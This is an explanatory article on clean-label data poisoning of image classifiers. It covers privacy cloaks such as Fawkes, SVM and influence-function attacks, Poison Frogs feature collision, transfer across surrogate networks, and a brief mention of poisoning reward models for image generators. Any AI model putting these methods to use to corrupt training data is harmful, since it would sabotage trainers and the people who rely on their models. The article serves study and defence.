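# Data poisoning by small perturbations: attacks on classifiers trained on published data

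## What it means to poison a classifier with small changes to its training data

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the person making the change wants. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of several classes. It can be poisoned with a perturbation, a pattern of pixel adjustments that alters what the classifier learns from a picture and is ideally too small for a viewer to notice. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

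Suppose someone posts photographs of their face and their dog on a public profile. A crawler, a program that moves from page to page and downloads what it finds, copies them. The trainer, whoever collects the data and trains the model, then uses them as examples. Clearview AI, which sells face search to government agencies, advertises more than 60 billion images scraped from the internet, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. Photos can also reach a trainer without a crawler. According to a US Federal Trade Commission settlement described in PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026), the dating site OkCupid passed nearly three million user photos to the face recognition company Clarifai without telling the users. OkCupid admitted no wrongdoing. Clarifai has since confirmed that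 it deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

People who post photos of themselves may not want a face recognition system trained on those photos to recognise them. Before posting, they can add a small perturbation to each photo, designed to make the system learn a wrong representation of their face and later fail to recognise them in unaltered photos. Fawkes, a tool from 2020, computes these perturbations, known as cloaks.

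An outsider can use the same technique to make a classifier mislabel one particular picture. In an example from *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), slightly altered photographs of Labrador retrievers, all correctly labeled, cause a newly trained network to classify one chosen photograph of an otter as a dog. *Witches' Brew* also sketches a higher-stakes case in which an attacker alters a few of the training images for a luggage scanner, and the trained scanner then passes the attacker's suitcase as safe. Neither the otter photograph nor the suitcase needs to be altered.

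In this field, whoever makes the perturbation is called the attacker, whatever their motive, and whoever trains the classifier is called the victim. These terms fit the luggage case well but the face recognition case rather badly, though the mathematics is largely the same in both.

### How a classifier learns, and three ways to train one

A neural network takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class. The scores depend on the network's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. The trainer sets these using labelled examples, each an image paired with its class. For each batch of examples, the trainer runs the images through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the scores depart from the labels. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss most quickly, so the trainer moves the weights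 a small step the opposite way and then repeats the process with the next batch. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, and training usually takes many.

Training on a perturbed photograph of a dog changes the classifier's weights by the same process as training on any other photograph of a dog, and the attacker influences only the direction of the change. A trainer can check the data first, or inspect and repair the model before deploying it. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a training pipeline that has a place for each of these steps. Checking by eye is hard at the usual scale. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) notes that Open Images, one public collection of scraped pictures, holds about 9 million.

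All the layers of a network except the last can serve as a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector, or list of numbers. The last layer uses this vector to classify the image, in effect drawing boundaries between classes in the space of these vectors. Two images that look quite different to a person can have vectors that are close together, and an attacker can exploit this to poison the classifier.

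Face search also depends on a feature extractor. Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech account of Clearview, describes how the software derives a vector from a photograph of a face, then looks for matches among the vectors in a database. A published photo may therefore help train the feature extractor, or it may only supply a stored vector under someone's name, without changing any of the model's weights. A cloak can work in the second case too, by making the stored vector wrong.

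Trainers often start from a network that somebody else has already trained. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, described this as fast becoming the most common way to use deep learning, because large models have so many parameters and need so much data that training from scratch, with random initial weights in every layer, is impractical for most people. The trainer can freeze the pretrained feature extractor and train only a new last layer on top of it, or fine-tune all the layers, which changes the extractor too.

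These training choices strongly affect how well a poisoning attack works, so a success rate means little without knowing them. If the extractor stays frozen and the attacker has a copy, the attacker can compute exactly which vector each poison (each altered training example) will have when training ends. If all layers are fine-tuned, the vectors drift. If the network is trained from scratch, the extractor that will process the poison does not yet exist when the attacker computes it. De Gaspari and colleagues accordingly call poisoning considerably more effective against pretrained networks, and Geiping and colleagues report that methods designed around a nearly fixed extractor lose much of their effect on networks trained from scratch.

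### What the attacker alters, when, and what then fails

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by whether they target the training stage or a finished model, and by whether they target integrity (the model gives the output the attacker wants) or availability (the model stops being useful). Researchers repeatedly study four kinds of attack on image classifiers.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | When | Which inputs then fail |
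|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The test input | After training | The altered input |
| Targeted poisoning | Training examples | Before training | One or a few chosen inputs, themselves unaltered |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training examples and the test input | Before training, and again at test time | Any input that carries the attacker's pattern |
| Availability poisoning | Training examples | Before training | Inputs in general |

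Face recognition illustrates the differences between evasion, backdoors and targeted poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues cite printed eyeglass frames that mislead a face recognition system while someone wears them. This is evasion, because the attacker has not tampered with the model and the effect ends when the glasses come off. For a backdoor, Schwarzschild and colleagues imagine an attacker who tampers with training images so that a vision system fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the shirt, but doesn't have to decide in advance who will wear it. In targeted poisoning, the attacker must choose the target, the input to be misclassified, before computing the poisons, but never has to modify it.

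The attacks also differ in how easily the trainer notices them. Availability poisoning lowers overall accuracy, so ordinary performance checks usually reveal it. A targeted attack, as Geiping and colleagues point out, leaves accuracy on training and validation data almost unchanged, so the trainer sees nothing wrong until the model is given the target.

Cloaks do not fit neatly into the table. The user alters only training data, as in targeted poisoning, but wants the system to fail on every new photo of one person, including photos not yet taken. The nearest entry in NIST's taxonomy is probably subpopulation poisoning, which affects all inputs from a group that shares certain features. Geiping and colleagues list concealing users among the possible goals of poisoning.

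Few cases of data poisoning outside the laboratory are documented, although a 2020 survey of 28 organisations, cited by Schwarzschild and colleagues, found that they feared it more than any other attack on machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues name three cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016, mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples submitted to the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them, and none of the cases involved a small perturbation of an image. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, but they also write that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that trainers use. The second point seems more relevant to scraped images, since an attacker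 only needs to post a picture to begin.

### Clean labels, the poison budget and the perturbation bound

An attacker who could choose the labels would not need perturbations. They could add the otter photograph itself to the training set with the label "dog", and the network would learn that label. Research on targeted poisoning therefore concentrates on clean-label attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues define as attacks in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels.

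That restriction is realistic when someone else supplies the label. A human inspector assigns it in the luggage case. For scraped faces, it can come from the page around the photograph. A patent that Clearview obtained in 2022 describes a crawler that collects face images together with personal information, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*.

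Other authors define "clean-label" by appearance. De Gaspari and colleagues call a poison clean-label if a human observer would still give it its original label, so an altered picture of a boat must still look like a boat. This definition differs from one based on control of the labels, because an attacker without that control may still distort the picture badly. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated several attacks whose inventors had presented them as clean-label and found plainly visible damage in some of the poisons, including a cat so unrecognisable that anyone inspecting the image would have thrown it out.

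One of the two numbers that describe how much an attacker may change is the poison budget, the number or share of training examples the attacker may alter. Geiping and colleagues usually keep it below 1%, and in their best-known setting it is 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, 0.1% is 50 images. Most papers state the budget as a percentage. Schwarzschild and colleagues object to this because an attack's success at a fixed percentage can still depend strongly on the size of the dataset. Stating both the number of altered examples and the size of the dataset is safer.

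The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel. A digital image normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A bound of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A change of 8 is about 3% of the full range, which is hard to see in an ordinary photograph.

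In symbols, the condition is $\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the perturbation and $\|\Delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The condition doesn't limit how many values change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 in total, and the attacker may move every value up or down by as much as 8. Together, these small changes can form a strong signal even though the pattern is faint. Bounds vary between papers. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared attacks, one of which used a bound of 25.5/255, a tenth of the full range, and produced an extremely noisy image of an aeroplane.

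### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

The attacker chooses perturbations, and the trainer then trains on the result. Since the attacker cares only about the model that comes out at the end, choosing well means predicting what training will do. Geiping and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another. For a single target it reads:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

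The right-hand side is ordinary training on $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, where the attacker adds a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to image $i$. The perturbation stays within ε for the $P$ images in the poison budget and is zero for the others. $F(x,\theta)$ is the network's output on image $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The trainer looks for weights that minimize the average loss, and $\theta(\Delta)$ is the weights found for the attacker's choice of $\Delta$.

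The left-hand side is the attacker's aim. Here $x^t$ is the target and $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the false label the attacker wants for it, so a small loss means that the finished network gives the target that label. In the example of De Gaspari and colleagues, the classifier separates cats from dogs. The attacker perturbs some pictures of cats (the base images) so that a network trained on them under their correct label classifies one particular picture of a dog as a cat.

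Other kinds of poisoning change only the left-hand side. For a backdoor, the attacker's loss is computed over many test images with the pattern added to them. For availability poisoning, the attacker maximises the loss on ordinary test data.

To improve a poison step by step, the attacker has to know how changing one pixel of one training image would change the loss on the target. That pixel affects the target only through the final weights, $\theta(\Delta)$, which depend on the entire training run. Training on 50,000 images in batches of 100 takes 500 steps per epoch, or 20,000 steps in 40 epochs, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Calculating the exact effect requires differentiating back through all 20,000 steps. Each time the attacker adjusts the perturbations, the training run changes and the attacker has to repeat the calculation. Geiping and colleagues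 call this intractable for deep networks, although researchers have solved the problem directly for simpler models such as logistic regression.

More computing power would remove only part of the difficulty. The training loss of a deep network has many minima, and which one a run approaches depends on the random initial weights, the order of the batches, and data augmentation, which is the random cropping and flipping of images during training. The attacker usually knows none of these, so needs perturbations that work for most of the networks that training might plausibly produce.

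Practical attacks replace the inner problem with one that takes less compute. Poison Frogs (2018) holds the feature extractor fixed and moves each poison towards the target in feature space, without simulating training. Such a shortcut works to the extent that it predicts the result of the trainer's actual run.

### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) and the training settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, though they may be able to submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box assumptions are very strong, but defend them as a way to test a system against the worst case.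 De Gaspari and colleagues use them this way, testing whether their defence still works when the attacker has the training data, the training procedure and the feature extractor. White-box tests are better evidence that a defence works than that an attack is a practical threat, because few real attackers would know so much.

Geiping and colleagues start with a grey-box setting, where the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its initial weights, the batches or the augmentation. An attacker who doesn't know the trainer's model usually computes the poisons on a surrogate, a model that the attacker trains or downloads, and relies on transfer, which means that a perturbation computed on one model also works against another. Vassilev and colleagues report that transfer depends mainly on how inherently vulnerable the trainer's model is and how complex the surrogate is.

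The definition of a black-box attack was clearly written for evasion, where the attacker has a finished model to query. Someone who poisons data may have nothing to query, because the trainer has not built the model yet. People who cloak their own photographs are normally in this position. They cannot know which companies will copy the pictures or which feature extractor those companies will use, so they depend entirely on transfer.

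## The first attacks: support vector machines and influence functions

One early poisoning attack needed very little knowledge of the trainer. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate email. The attacker only sends emails, which the filter's owner then uses as training examples of spam. If each email contains a whole English dictionary, the filter begins to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. For example, before smoothing, a word that appears in 5 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails has a score of 0, but 101 attack emails raise it to about 0.95. In the experiment, adding 101 emails to a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. However, the attack emails were very long, and when they made up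 2% of the messages, they contained about seven times as many words as all the others combined.

Nelson and colleagues also tested an early form of targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one particular legitimate email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills the attack emails with words that the target email is likely to contain. With 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 target emails when the attacker guessed 30% of their words.

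An attacker who can change labels can take a simpler approach and mislabel some examples without altering them. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) applied this to the support vector machine (SVM), a widely used classifier at the time. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, searched for the most damaging labels to flip within a fixed budget. Random flips can do far less damage than the best ones, according to Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. But finding the best ones is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in general), so attackers use approximations. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still treats label flipping as a separate category.

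### One inserted point against a support vector machine

An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on either side. Only some training points, the support vectors, affect where the boundary lies. These are the points on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary. A point on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin could move a little without changing the boundary.

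A year after their work on label noise, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, looked for the single training point that would do an SVM the most harm. Their attacker copies an image from one class and gives the copy the other class's label, then adjusts the copy's pixels to raise the SVM's loss on $m$ separate validation images:

$$L(x_c)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\;1-y_k\,f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

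Here $x_c$ is the inserted point, $y_k$ is the label (+1 or −1) of validation image $x_k$, and $f_{x_c}$ is the output of an SVM whose training set includes $x_c$. A validation image adds nothing to the loss if it lies on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, and adds more the further it lies on the wrong side. This is again the two-level problem, with one poison and no particular target.

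The attacker solves it by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the pixels by a small step in the direction that raises $L$ fastest, until $L$ stops rising. Finding this direction is hard because $f$ depends on $x_c$ through training, but for an SVM the attacker can calculate that dependence. Some support vectors lie exactly on the edge of the margin, and they must stay there as the SVM adjusts to a slight move of $x_c$. This requirement gives a set of linear equations, which the attacker solves to find how fast the trained SVM changes as $x_c$ moves. The attacker can therefore find the best direction without retraining the SVM for every possible change.

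The equations hold only while no training point crosses the edge of the margin, so Biggio and colleagues took tiny, fixed-size steps and updated the SVM after each one. The loss also has many local peaks, and gradient ascent finds a good one, but not necessarily the highest.

"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tests its attack on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, using three pairs of digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each SVM was trained on 100 images. Adding one poisoned image to the training set raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, a much larger increase than that caused by flipping one label without changing the pixels.

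Those figures come from what Biggio and colleagues call "exemplary runs". When they averaged over many random training sets, the error grew steadily as they inserted more points, but it varied a lot from run to run. A single point also has far more effect in a training set of 100 images than it would in a scraped dataset.

The finished poison images looked odd. The lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened to look more like a 1, and a 4 labelled as a 0 gained a ring of noise around its edge. Biggio and colleagues listed the need to control the labels as an important practical limitation, because a person labelling the inserted image might not give it the label the attack requires.

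### Neural networks: differentiating back through training

The same reasoning extends to other classifiers whose training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that any low point training settles into is the lowest one. At the bottom of the bowl the gradient of the training loss is zero. If a poison moves slightly, the bottom moves too, and the weights have to shift by just enough to make the gradient zero again. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the gradient that the attacker needs as

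$$\nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A}=\nabla_{x_c}L-(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_{w}\mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_{w}^{2}\mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_{w}L$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the attacker's objective, $L$ is the validation loss, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $w$ is the weights. The first term covers any direct effect of the poison on the validation loss, and for a neural network there is none. The rest is the effect through training. The matrix $\nabla_{w}^{2}\mathcal{L}$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the training loss and describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction.

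This formula is hard to apply to neural networks. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with 450,000 weights has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries. An attacker can multiply the Hessian by a vector without writing the matrix out. A more serious difficulty is that the formula assumes training has reached the minimum almost exactly, and people who train deep networks often stop well before then.

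Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption about the minimum and differentiated through the training steps. If training takes $T$ steps, the final weights are an explicit function of the poison, so the attacker can apply the chain rule backwards from step $T$ to step 1, adding up the poison's effect at each step. This normally requires storing the weights from every step, which takes too much memory for a large network. In back-gradient optimisation, the attacker stores only the final weights and runs training in reverse, adding back at each step what gradient descent had subtracted. The computation grows in proportion to $T$, which the attacker can keep small by simulating only part of the training. The main digit experiments used 60 steps.

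The method worked well on small models. With 100 training emails and poisons making up 15% of the training set, the error of two linear spam classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and that of a network with one hidden layer of ten units rose to 25%. On all ten MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images, less than 6% poisons almost doubled the error of logistic regression, a linear classifier. An attack meant to get 8s classified as 3s raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% with less than 4% poisons.

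The attack had little effect on a deep network. Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poisons to 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 and trained a convolutional network, the standard design for images, with more than 450,000 weights. Its error rose slightly, but not significantly. In the same test, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%. Poisons computed on logistic regression also had no effect on the convolutional network, although poisons transferred well between the two linear spam classifiers.

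Muñoz-González and colleagues took this as a preliminary sign that deep networks resist small amounts of poison better than other classifiers. The attacker's goal may partly explain the result, since the ten images had to raise the error on test images in general, whereas the later attack in *Witches' Brew* had to change the classification of only one target. The ten poisons had false labels, so this wasn't a clean-label attack, even though the changes to their pixels were too small to see.

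### Influence functions

A few months earlier, Koh and Liang (2017) had used closely related mathematics to poison a classifier with correctly labelled photographs. Their paper, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, was mainly about explaining predictions. They used influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, to estimate how much each training example had contributed to a given prediction.

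Suppose a classifier represents each image by a single number and assigns it to the class whose mean is nearer. The first class has ten training points with a mean of 0, and the second has ten with a mean of 10. The boundary is at 5, so a target at 5.3 falls in the second class. The attacker moves one point of the first class by 8, towards the second class. This raises the first mean by 8/10, to 0.8, and moves the boundary to (0.8 + 10)/2 = 5.4. The classifier now puts the target in the first class, though the attacker has changed neither the target nor any label.

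Moving a training point by one unit shifts the boundary by 1/20 of a unit, and this rate is the point's influence on the boundary. To push the boundary past the target, the attacker must move one point by more than 6 units, or two points by more than 3 units each. With 100 points in each class, the rate falls to 1/200, and a single point would have to move by more than 60 units.

For a model with many weights, Koh and Liang start by giving one training example $z$ slightly more weight in the training loss. The loss on a test example then changes at the rate

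$$-\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_z$$

where each $g$ is a gradient with respect to the weights, calculated on the trained model. From right to left:

- $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It is small for an example that the model already fits well, so such an example has little influence.
- $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian of the average training loss. It accounts for the resistance of the other training examples. The weights move easily in directions where changing them hardly affects the training loss, and barely at all where the loss rises steeply.
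- $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the test example, and converts the shift in the weights into a change in that loss.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on $z$.

Removing an example from a training set of $n$ changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the formula also estimates the effect of removal without retraining.

An attacker wants to alter an image, and replacing it with an altered version amounts to removing the old image and adding the new one. If the pixels change by a small amount $\delta$, the loss on the target changes by approximately

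$$-\frac{1}{n}\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,J\,\delta$$

The new factor, the matrix $J$, describes how each pixel of the training image affects $g_z$, the gradient that the image contributes to training. Multiplying out everything in front of $\delta$ gives one number for each pixel value. To push the target towards the wrong class, the attacker raises the pixel values whose numbers are positive and lowers those whose numbers are negative. Koh and Liang point out that this attack is mathematically equivalent to the one Biggio and colleagues used on SVMs.

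### Dogs and fish

Koh and Liang tested the attack on Inception v3, a pretrained image network, with every layer frozen except the last. They trained that layer on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish, and the network then classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. They targeted each of those 591 in turn, perturbing one training photograph for 100 steps and retraining the last layer after every step.

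Changing one training photograph per target flipped the classification of 335 targets, or 57%. Changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one. (A year later, Poison Frogs reached 100% on the same task with a single poison per target.) One poison could also flip several targets. By altering a photograph that showed both a dog and a fish, Koh and Liang flipped 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog. The model was less confident about that photograph than about any other in the training set, which gave it an unusually large influence.

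The perturbations were far smaller than the bound of 8/255 common in later work. Koh and Liang required every poison to have the same 8-bit representation as the original photograph. Saving the poison as an ordinary 8-bit image file would therefore round away the perturbation, and posting that file online would have no more effect than posting the original. The attacker also knew the feature extractor and all the training data. The experiment is strong evidence that a retrained last layer can be very sensitive to one training image, but weaker evidence that an outsider could exploit this with scraped photographs.

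Such a faint perturbation works because the extractor amplifies it. The poisons moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and its class mean in pixel space, but by about the full corresponding distance in the last feature layer. This shift in the features is comparable to the jump of 8 in the example with two means, and Koh and Liang noted that a defender might spot it by examining the features. They also expected the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

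### Where influence estimates fail

With a frozen feature extractor, training the last layer amounts to logistic regression, a convex problem. The influence formula assumes that the loss is strictly convex and twice differentiable, and that the weights minimise it. Training all the layers of a deep network generally breaks these assumptions.

Koh and Liang argued that the estimates remain useful. They tested them on a convolutional network that had not converged, after adding a correction to its Hessian. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual effects of removal had a correlation of 0.86. However, the network had only 2,616 weights, and they measured the actual effects by continuing training from the existing weights, which is an easier test than restarting from random weights.

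Results on larger networks were worse. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported that influence estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in ResNet-50, which is much deeper. The estimates were highly imprecise on ImageNet, a far larger image collection. Their quality also depended on the network's width, the training settings and the choice of test image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) because they thought the cause of this fragility was still unclear.

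Influence estimates can also go wrong when many training examples change at once. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group can change the weights a lot, while the standard formula is accurate only for small changes. They added second-order terms, which improved the estimates for linear models. An attacker who perturbs 50 images at a time may well face the same problem.

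Attackers can tolerate some error in the estimates, since they need only a useful direction for each step and can retrain to check the result. Retraining a network's last layer 100 times on 1,800 photographs takes little compute, but retraining every layer of a large network that many times takes much more.

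## Poison Frogs and the polytope attacks: one chosen image, a fine-tuned network

An attacker who has a copy of the trainer's feature extractor can poison the last layer without estimating influence or seeing the other training images. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues introduced this method, which they called feature collision, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). The attacker takes a base image, such as a photograph of a dog, and adjusts its pixels until the extractor gives it nearly the same vector as the target, such as a photograph of a fish. A person still labels the adjusted image "dog".

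The attacker looks for the image

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, $t$ is the target and $b$ is the base image. The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space. The second is the squared distance between the poison and the base image in pixels. A large $\beta$ keeps the poison looking like the base image, while a small one lets its features come closer to the target's.

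These aims conflict less than one might expect, because the extractor in the main experiment reduces the many thousands of pixel values in a typical photograph to 2,048 features. Many different images therefore have almost the same features, and some look like the base image. Shafahi and colleagues found that the attack takes fewer steps when the base image has a higher resolution.

The attacker starts from the base image and alternates between two updates:

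$$\hat{x}_i=x_{i-1}-\lambda\,\nabla_x\|f(x_{i-1})-f(t)\|_2^2,\qquad x_i=\frac{\hat{x}_i+\lambda\beta\,b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

The first is a gradient step of size $\lambda$, which brings the poison's features closer to the target's. The second replaces the image with a weighted average of itself and the base image. If $\lambda\beta$ is 0.1, for example, every pixel moves an eleventh of the way back to its original value.

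Before retraining, the network would classify the poison as a fish, but its label is "dog", so the loss on it is high and it has a lot of influence on training. The extractor is frozen, so the poison's features stay fixed and training can only move the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side too. Training doesn't correct this mistake, because the target isn't in the training set.

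### One poison against a retrained last layer

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the dogs and fish that Koh and Liang had used, with the same Inception v3 network. They trained the last layer from random weights on 900 photographs of each class plus one poison. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different test photograph as the target, and the network misclassified every target. Its median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%. Test accuracy was 99.5% before the poisoning and fell by 0.2% on average and 0.4% in the worst case.

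Poison Frogs also measured the angle between the last layer's weights after training with and without the poison. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first epoch. An attack that takes effect this early probably doesn't depend much on how long training lasts.

Koh and Liang had flipped 57% of their targets with one poison, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. They altered a photograph that was already in the training set, whereas Shafahi and colleagues added a new one. Koh and Liang's perturbations were also too faint for an ordinary image file to store. When Shafahi and colleagues capped the change to each pixel at 2/255, which is faint but large enough to store, feature collision still succeeded every time.

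The 100% success rate depends on the size of the training set, as Shafahi and colleagues pointed out. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples. Each example places one condition on the weights, and when there are more weights than conditions, some choice of weights satisfies every condition, whatever the labels. The layer was therefore certain to learn the poison's label. With many more examples than weights, training might leave the poison misclassified, and the attack would fail.

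A further experiment added cats as a third class, and the attack again succeeded on all 100 targets. But this doesn't test the caveat, because the three-class last layer has more weights (6,144) than there are images (about 2,700). De Gaspari and colleagues later tested feature collision poisons on CIFAR-10, using a frozen extractor that the attacker knew, and found that a considerable share had no effect on the trained network.

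### When training changes every layer

Shafahi and colleagues next let training change all the layers. They took a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, that they had already trained on CIFAR-10, and trained it for ten more epochs at a low learning rate with the poison included. In their illustration, the target was an aeroplane and the base image was a frog.

The single poison failed, although it overlapped with the target in feature space before the extra training, as intended. After the training, the poison was back among the frogs, the target was still among the aeroplanes, and the last layer's decision boundary had barely moved.

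The poison had exploited flaws in the early layers that let a faint pattern on a frog produce the features of an aeroplane. Training on that frog with its correct label corrected the flaws. Defenders against evasion attacks do much the same deliberately in adversarial training, where they train the network on perturbed images with correct labels. When all layers are trainable, feature collision therefore undermines itself, because training on the poison makes the network ignore the perturbation.

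To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into each base image, at 30% target and 70% base, before computing the perturbation. They also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. To keep the target in its own class, the network then had to find features that separate the target from about 50 varied images that all contain traces of it. It often failed and put the target in the poisons' class. The last layer's boundary still rotated by only a fraction of a degree, so the attack worked by changing the features.

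With 50 poisons, the success rate was about 60% when the target was a bird and the base images were dogs, as estimated from 30 random trials. More poisons raised the rate, and a fainter overlay of 20% lowered it. For one target, the attack failed each time Shafahi and colleagues left out the overlay, the variety of base images or the feature collision.

The attack's success also depends on the target. With aeroplanes as targets and frogs as base images, it succeeded on 53% of random targets, but on 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied this pattern in several attacks, including feature collision, and found that a target is harder to poison if networks trained on clean data classify it correctly throughout training. They argue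 that an average over random targets hides this variation, and that researchers should report success on the hardest targets. An attacker who can choose among several targets will do better than the average, but one who needs a particular image misclassified may do much worse.

The overlay makes the poisons less convincing as clean-label examples. If a pixel has a value of 200 in the target and 100 in the base image, a 30% overlay raises the base value to 130. That change of 30 is almost four times the common bound of 8 out of 255. Shafahi and colleagues considered a 30% overlay hard to notice on CIFAR-10's tiny images, at least for someone who doesn't know the target, and a 50% overlay noticeable. The aeroplane overlays were more visible on frogs than the bird overlays were on dogs.

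Even without an overlay, the original objective does not guarantee a clean-label poison, as De Gaspari and colleagues note, because it penalises the total change to the image but does not limit the change to any single pixel. Later researchers generally set a fixed bound instead.

Shafahi and colleagues also suggested placing the target openly in the poison images. To have Bob recognised as Alice, an attacker could add Bob to group photographs in which Alice appears. The label "Alice" would still be correct, and the attack would not depend on people missing a faint pattern.

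### Why a collision often fails on another extractor

The attacker in these experiments knew the network and its weights. Shafahi and colleagues thought this reasonable because many trainers reuse the same few public networks. The assumption still holds in some newer systems. Reward models score a generator's images so that it can learn from the scores, and most of them rely on frozen image encoders such as CLIP. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) therefore used feature collision against them.

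An attacker who doesn't know the extractor has to compute the poisons on surrogates. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, first tried the obvious extension, making several poisons collide with the target on many surrogates at once. This caused two problems. Two images with the same features on every surrogate may still have different features on the trainer's extractor. Each surrogate also adds hundreds or thousands of numbers for every poison to match. With enough surrogates, the easiest way to match them all is to draw the target into the picture. In one example with a fish as the target and hooks as the base images, a fish's tail was visible in one poison and almost a whole fish in another.

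Zhu and colleagues therefore proposed surrounding the target with poisons. A two-dimensional example shows why this should transfer better. Suppose an extractor reduces each image to two numbers, a point on a plane, and the surrogate puts the target at (0, 0). The trainer's extractor puts each image up to one unit from where the surrogate puts it, in a direction the attacker cannot predict.

With feature collision, the attacker places three poisons at (0, 0), the target's position. The trainer's extractor might move all three to (1, 0) and the target to (−1, 0). A vertical boundary halfway between them then classifies the poisons as labeled and leaves the target in its own class. Training may well find such a boundary if other images of the target's class are on the left.

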